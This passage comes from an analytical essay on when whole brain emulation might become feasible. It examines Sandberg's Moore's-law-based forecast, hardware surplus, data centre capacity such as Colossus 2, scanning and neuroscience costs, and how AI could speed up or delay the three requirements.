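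A straight line fitted to a century of data can start below the true price in 2014, which would explain part of the second discrepancy. The Nordhaus results show no clear sign of the problem, so any mistake probably entered when Sandberg changed datasets. If so, the hardware dates are too late by six decade times, or 47 years at 7.8 years each. Correcting them would make the median without a ceiling earlier, at about 2068, or somewhat later where scanning or neuroscience caused a delay. The median of 2064 would also become earlier, but by less, because hardware sets the date in only 56 percent of those scenarios.

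### What yearly shocks would change

Sandberg lists several improvements to his model, including newer processor data and a growing uncertainty about Moore's law in the distant future. He also says that the output in many ways just combines "the author's own guesses".

Each scenario in his simulation follows a smooth curve exactly. A programmer could add the lasting shocks of Farmer and Lafond's model by drawing a random shock for each year and carrying it forward into all later prices.

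Including future shocks to computing prices would widen the range of dates only slightly. Fifty years ahead, these shocks shift the date at which computing reaches a given price by about 5 years if they resemble those in transistor prices, and 8 if they resemble those in DRAM prices. Both figures include the carry-over of 0.63 from one year to the next. The middle half of Sandberg's dates is 27 years wide, which for a bell curve means a standard deviation of 20 years. Adding an independent error of 8 years raises this to 21.6. The middle half would widen to 28 or 29 years. In practice it would widen less, because shocks to computing prices don't change the date if neuroscience is the last requirement to be met.

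Changes in the underlying rate would matter more. With the 19-year error estimated earlier from the three 20-year periods in Sandberg and Bostrom's data, the middle half of the range of dates would span up to 37 years.

Replacing the S-curves with a random walk with drift would narrow the forecast. From 2014 to 2100, the error formula gives a 90 percent interval of about 8 orders of magnitude with the volatility of transistor prices and 13 with that of DRAM, compared with 37 in Sandberg's model. His forecast for 2100 already contains more than enough uncertainty, but nearly all of it comes from ceilings that the data cannot determine. A random walk with a steady downward drift in prices also reaches any target eventually, so the scenarios in which there is never enough hardware would disappear. Whether those scenarios appear therefore depends on which model is assumed.

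### Surplus hardware at the time of arrival

When scanning or neuroscience is the last requirement to be met, computing keeps getting cheaper until then, so the hardware available for the first emulation could run many. Sandberg measures this surplus by the number of emulations that $1 million of computing can run when the first one arrives.

In hardware-limited scenarios, the number of emulations that $1 million can run lies between 0.001 and 1, because the project can only just afford a single emulation at a cost of $1 million to $1 billion. In other scenarios the number can be far higher. Across all scenarios, it is below 1,000 in half, but it reaches several billion in a quarter and 10<sup>16</sup> in a tenth. The largest values occur when the brain turns out to be simple to model and neuroscience takes a long time to discover this. Sandberg was unsure how much weight such cases deserve.

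A large surplus of hardware depends on rapid growth in computing power. Suppose $1 million buys one emulation on the day the hardware is ready, and neuroscience takes another 20 years. If computing power per dollar follows the price trend and grows tenfold every 8.2 years, $1 million would then buy about 275 emulations. For it to buy three billion, the delay would have to be 78 years at that rate, or 35 years at the Roadmap's supercomputer rate of tenfold growth every 3.7 years.

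Sandberg expected a large surplus of computing power to cause a sudden economic change, since an emulation that costs $1 million is roughly competitive with a human worker. Developers could also use the surplus to run emulations faster than a living brain, as far as communication between chips allows. A hardware limit creates a predictable gap between animal and human emulations. Without that gap, there would be less warning, and the breakthrough could follow decades of apparent failure.

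Whether a surplus exists today depends on how one counts it. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that one emulation needs about 20,000 H100s or their equivalent, and uses a forecast of 40 million such chips worldwide by the end of 2026. Those chips could run 2,000 emulations if a scan and a working model existed. Under the larger memory requirement worked out earlier, each emulation would need 38,000 to 63,000 chips, so they could run only about 600 to 1,000.

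By Sandberg's measure, there is hardly any hardware surplus yet. The 20,000 H100s needed for one emulation cost $520 million at $26,000 each, so $1 million buys about a five-hundredth of the hardware. This is within the range for a hardware-limited arrival, and the best-funded projects in his model could already afford the chips for an emulation with five compartments per neuron. If scanning and neuroscience took another 30 years, $1 million would buy enough hardware for about 9 emulations if computing per dollar grew tenfold every 8.2 years, and about 350 if it grew tenfold every 5.7 years.

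### How the condition disappears when others quote the date

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the 2026 RAND survey, repeats the 2064 figure but wrongly credits it to the 2008 Roadmap. It also omits the condition "if it ever arrives", and so leaves out the 20 percent of scenarios in which emulation never succeeds. It does mention that the timeline depends on which features of the brain an emulation has to include. The references for its appendix on forecasting methods include the Roadmap but not the 2014 paper. Language models drafted most of the survey's text, and human researchers checked and revised it.

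*Everything and More*, a philosophical critique of brain emulation in *The Journal of Philosophy*, makes a similar mistake without that kind of help. It cites the right paper but also leaves out the condition, and it attributes Sandberg's 50 percent to the success of connectomics, the mapping of connections between neurons. A footnote in the 2014 paper does mention connectomics projects as a sign that scanning research was getting started. But the date comes mostly from the computing curve and the guess about neuroscience, and scanning was the last requirement to be met in only 8 percent of scenarios.

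By the model's figures, dropping the condition raises the stated probability from 40 to 50 percent. It also assumes an answer to a question that specialists consider open. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, reports doubt that anyone will ever build an emulation as one of the reasons given for expecting it late. The quoted date also depends on which version of the paper a writer read. Someone who quoted the first version without the condition would have reported a 50 percent chance by 2059, although the underlying simulation gave about 25 percent across all scenarios.

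## When hardware stops deciding the date

Whole brain emulation requires a powerful enough computer, a brain scan and a working model of neurons, so it becomes possible only when the last of these is available. Uncertainty about Moore's law therefore affects the date only if the computer comes last.

### The latest of three dates

Suppose researchers are equally likely to meet each requirement on an early date or a late one, and that the three requirements are independent.

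| Requirement | Early date | Late date |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 2040 | 2060 |
| Scanning | 2045 | 2055 |
| Neuroscience | 2050 | 2070 |

These dates combine in eight equally likely ways. In four of them, neuroscience finishes last, in 2070. In the other four, the last to finish is hardware in 2060 (two cases), scanning in 2055 (one case) or neuroscience in 2050 (one case). The average emulation date is 2063. A forecaster who used only the middle date for each requirement would get 2060, which is too early because a delay in any one of the three is enough to delay emulation.

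If a forecaster learned in advance that the hardware would arrive in 2040, the average emulation date would be about 2061, and if it would arrive in 2060, about 2065. That 20-year difference in the hardware date changes the average by less than four years. Delaying hardware by one year delays the average emulation date by a fraction of a year equal to the probability that hardware is the last requirement to be met. That is 0.56 years in Sandberg's main simulation and 0.32 in the version with the Nordhaus data, where neuroscience was last in 51 percent of scenarios and scanning in 17 percent.

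Sandberg points out that if computing grows faster than his straight-line fits predict, the date depends more on scanning and neuroscience, and the forecast becomes less certain. A forecaster could try to estimate how long the neuroscience will take from similar past projects, but Sandberg expects that nobody will know which projects are similar until it is too late for the comparison to help.

### Paying instead of waiting

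If computing per dollar grows tenfold every 8.2 years, each tenfold increase in budget lets a project afford its hardware 8.2 years earlier. A project with $1 billion can then afford it about 25 years before a project with $1 million. A large budget saves less time when progress is faster. On the 2008 supercomputer trend, the $1 billion project would be only 11 years ahead.

AI companies have been spending enormous sums on computing capacity instead of waiting for it to get cheaper. Epoch AI finds that the record for capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. The performance that a dollar buys grew only about 1.5-fold a year from 2023 to 2025, so spending on the record site must have more than doubled each year. Treating the growth of the largest sites as a price trend would repeat the mistake in the 2008 supercomputer formula.

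Spending cannot grow this fast for long. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the capital cost of that data centre, owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, at $35.8 billion in August 2026. If the cost of the record site kept growing 2.2-fold a year, it would reach about $1.8 trillion by August 2031. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was already on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

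### What the largest data centre could run

In Epoch AI's current figures, Colossus 2 is the largest AI data centre by computing capacity, with the peak performance of 1.475 million H100s. In August the figure was 1.112 million, which Epoch AI converted to 2.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> 8-bit operations a second. The same conversion now gives 2.9 × 10<sup>21</sup>.

An emulation that needs 32-bit arithmetic would get far less computing power from Colossus 2. The site uses Blackwell chips, each of which counts as about 2.5 H100s at low precision but is only 1.2 times as fast as an H100 at 32 bits. Its capacity corresponds to roughly 580,000 Blackwell chips, which together perform about 4.7 × 10<sup>19</sup> 32-bit operations a second.

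| Arithmetic | Operations per second | Compared with 10<sup>18</sup> | Compared with 10<sup>22</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit, matrix units | 2.9 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 2,900 times | 29 percent |
| 16-bit, matrix units | 1.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 1,500 times | 15 percent |
| 32-bit, ordinary units | 4.7 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 47 times | 0.5 percent |

A spiking network that needs 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s would use about a fiftieth of the site's peak computing power. Even if moving data limited the chips to 1 percent of their peak speed, the whole site could run the network at about half the speed of a living brain. The site also has enough memory. The 330,000 GB300 chips it had by June hold about 95 petabytes, and the model with five compartments per neuron needs 3 to 5 petabytes.

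The site is about 200 times too slow at 32 bits to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP/s, the 2008 figure for electrophysiology. It might also be hard to use as one machine. Epoch AI counts neighbouring buildings as one data centre whether or not a network joins them, and warns in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) that several customers can share a site. Its estimates of a site's power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time, and a factor of 1.4 equals about a year of growth on the trend for all GPUs.

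At the August cost per unit of capacity, Colossus 2 is now an investment of about $47 billion. The table below projects its 32-bit price-performance forward, assuming a tenfold gain every 8.2 years, for a project that spends that much and one that spends $1 billion.

| Speed needed (FLOP/s) | Ready for $1 billion | Ready for $47 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>18</sup> (spiking network) | now | now |
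| 10<sup>21</sup> (electrophysiology, recalculated) | 2051 | 2037 |
| 10<sup>22</sup> (electrophysiology, as published) | 2059 | 2046 |
| 10<sup>25</sup> (metabolism) | 2084 | 2070 |

Someone could therefore buy a computer today that is powerful enough for a first emulation with fairly simple neurons, but they would have no scan to load into it and no tested model to run. For more detailed emulations, hardware could still be the last requirement to be met, depending on how much someone will pay and how long the other requirements take.

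### Estimates for scanning and neuroscience

Schons gives dates that he calls optimistic: the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and the first human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Both estimates assume that researchers first succeed with a brain of under a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's or a larval zebrafish's, which he thinks possible in three to eight years for about $100 million. He says that costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the mouse emulation could take ten years longer and the human one 20 to 50 years longer. A 50-year delay would put the first human emulation in the late 2090s.

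Schons's date for human emulation is also for an easier goal than copying a particular person. He expects the first emulations to be generic, without anyone's memories or personality, because researchers will almost certainly have to combine data from many individuals.

He estimates that the wiring diagram of the first human brain would cost about $100 billion, scaling up from the mouse at current prices for microscopes and storage. That is more than the tens of billions he gives for the entire emulation, so he must be assuming cheaper equipment or better methods for the lower figure. He does not say how quickly he expects costs to fall.

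The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates the cost of scanning a human brain by two methods. Electron microscopy would take about 190,000 microscope-years and cost around $100 billion. Expansion microscopy uses a gel to swell the tissue until ordinary light microscopes can show the synapses. With faster optics, it would take about 16,000 microscope-years and cost around $4 billion, but nobody has yet combined those optics with the required tissue preparation. Both estimates use today's equipment prices, and neither depends much on the price of computing.

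### Technologies that a forecast leaves out

A forecast with three requirements may still be too simple. Alstott (2014), in *Will We Hit a Wall?*, argues that emulation depends on a network of technologies and that most forecasts consider only a fraction of it. The slowest technology may be among those left out. Emulation becomes possible only when the last required technology is ready, so leaving one out can make the forecast earlier but not later.

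The chance that every required technology will be ready by a given date falls quickly as the number of technologies grows. If three independent technologies each have an 80 percent chance of being ready by 2050, there is a 51 percent chance that all three will be ready by then. With ten, the chance is 11 percent. Real technologies often advance together, which makes the drop less severe.

Alstott also argues that forecasters can find bottlenecks even when their forecasts are noisy. A technology that is 40 years behind the rest still stands out if each forecast date is uncertain by ten years. Researchers who identify it early can work on it instead of on something that would have been ready in time anyway.

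Recording brain activity may be one such bottleneck, and forecasters can extrapolate its progress the same way they extrapolate computing. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the data rate of neural recordings has grown about a hundredfold since 2008, or tenfold every eight or nine years. The best optical recordings sample a million neurons 20 times a second. Schons estimates that recording every neuron in a human brain would take 17 trillion samples a second, almost a million times as many. At the recent growth rate, reaching that would take about 50 years.

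Researchers may not have to record all the activity of a large brain to emulate it. Schons expects them to infer much of that activity from structure and molecules, which they can measure in dead tissue. He calls this approach speculative, and Zanichelli and colleagues describe inferring function from structure as an unsolved problem. If the approach fails, the need to record brain activity could delay a human emulation well beyond the date when computers are ready.

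### Where cheaper computing still matters

Even when hardware is not the last requirement, its price affects the others, because storing the images from a scan is expensive. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024) calculates that a human brain imaged in cubes 18 nanometres wide would produce 206 exabytes of raw data. At the 2023 price of $11 per terabyte, the disks would cost $2.3 billion, compared with less than $1 million for a mouse. With cubes 10 nanometres wide, which Schons treats as typical, the human figure rises to about $13 billion. A project could compress the images, or trace the neurons as it goes and then delete the images, but deleting them would prevent anyone from checking for mistakes later.

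By the memo's operation counts, tracing the neurons would take roughly 30 to 3,000 H100s running for a year, depending on the method. At $2 an hour per chip, this would cost between $0.5 million and $50 million. The memo's upper estimate is only $5 million, which is inconsistent with its own operation count for the more expensive method. Colossus 2 could finish the job in less than a day.

Working out how neurons change with experience could require far more computing. One option in the memo is to simulate the molecules in a small part of a neuron for minutes or hours of biological time. A single run might take 10,000 to a million H100-hours. A million runs would cost $20 billion to $2 trillion at today's prices and occupy Colossus 2 for nine months to 77 years. Laboratory experiments could supply a million measurements for about $100 million, though each simulation yields more information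 than an experiment that destroys the neuron. If researchers depend on such simulations, slower progress in computing will delay the neuroscience too, and forecasts that treat the hardware and neuroscience dates as independent will understate the importance of Moore's law.

Hardware prices matter most for running many emulations. The memo estimates that one emulation takes 10,000 to 40,000 H100 equivalents and costs $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. At its middle figure of $40,000, a million emulations would cost about $350 trillion a year, roughly three times the output of the world economy. A larger budget can bring the first emulation forward, but running a million would require cheaper hardware.

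These running costs assume $2 an hour for each H100, a current rental price. The memo uses them to argue that an emulation costs 40 to 200 times as much as a skilled person paid $200 an hour. But the memo predicts that emulation is decades away unless AI advances dramatically, and prices will have changed by then. If computing per dollar grows tenfold every 8.2 years, the upper estimate of $40,000 an hour falls to about $80 by 2048. If it grows tenfold in 23 years, the rate imec expects for logic density, the cost is still about $4,400. The first emulations of the late 2040s could therefore cost less than human workers or far more, depending on the trend.

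The memo's comparison with AI systems is more robust. By the memo's estimate, having an emulation write a short memo would cost about a million times as much as having an AI model write it. Cheaper chips do little to close that gap because they reduce both costs.

### How AI could change the trends

AI has already changed one forecast. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that human proofreading of a mouse brain's wiring diagram would cost $7 billion to $21 billion, and that the whole project could take 17 years. Schons now thinks about five years and $100 million could be enough. Part of the change comes from PATHFINDER, a Google Research AI tool that reduces human proofreading about 80-fold. The cost of mapping a neuron had fallen from $16,500 for the worm in 1986 to about $100 in recent work on small animals, or tenfold every 17 years. At that rate, an 80-fold reduction would have taken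 more than 30 years.

Schons doubts that such gains will multiply across the whole project. The project has dozens of steps that depend on one another, and many involve handling tissue, which can go only as fast as chemistry and physics allow. If half of a 20-year programme is laboratory work that AI cannot shorten, the programme still takes at least ten years.

The memo is more optimistic about what very capable AI could do, but it also sets a minimum time. Cultured neurons need one to three months to mature before researchers can test them. They would then have to scan a mouse brain and check the resulting emulation before starting on a human. The memo estimates that even with superhuman AI and about $10 billion of equipment, the work would take at least six months, and more realistically over a year. It forecasts AI that can match people at most cognitive work within 20 years, and probably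 within five to ten. On that view, emulation could become possible in the 2030s if someone still wanted to fund it. *Futures with Digital Minds* also lists AI as a possible catalyst for emulation.

AI could speed up chip design, which has to provide more of the improvement now that transistors are shrinking slowly. It would have less effect on factories. Shiller (2026) argues in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* that even human-level AI would not immediately remove infrastructure and supply-chain limits. Shiller is fairly comfortable extending current trends to 2030, but warns that such AI could put a "radical kink" in later projections.

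AI could also delay emulation, because demand from AI companies pushes up hardware prices and steers chip design towards low-precision arithmetic. If AI systems do cognitive work far more cheaply than emulations could, investors will have less reason to pay for brain scanning.

Faster progress in scanning and neuroscience would make the computing trend more important again. In the three-date example, suppose AI brings both forward by 15 years but doesn't change the hardware date. The average emulation date is then about 2047 if hardware arrives in 2040, and 2060 if it arrives in 2060. That 20-year difference in hardware dates now moves the average by more than 12 years, compared with less than four without the speedup.
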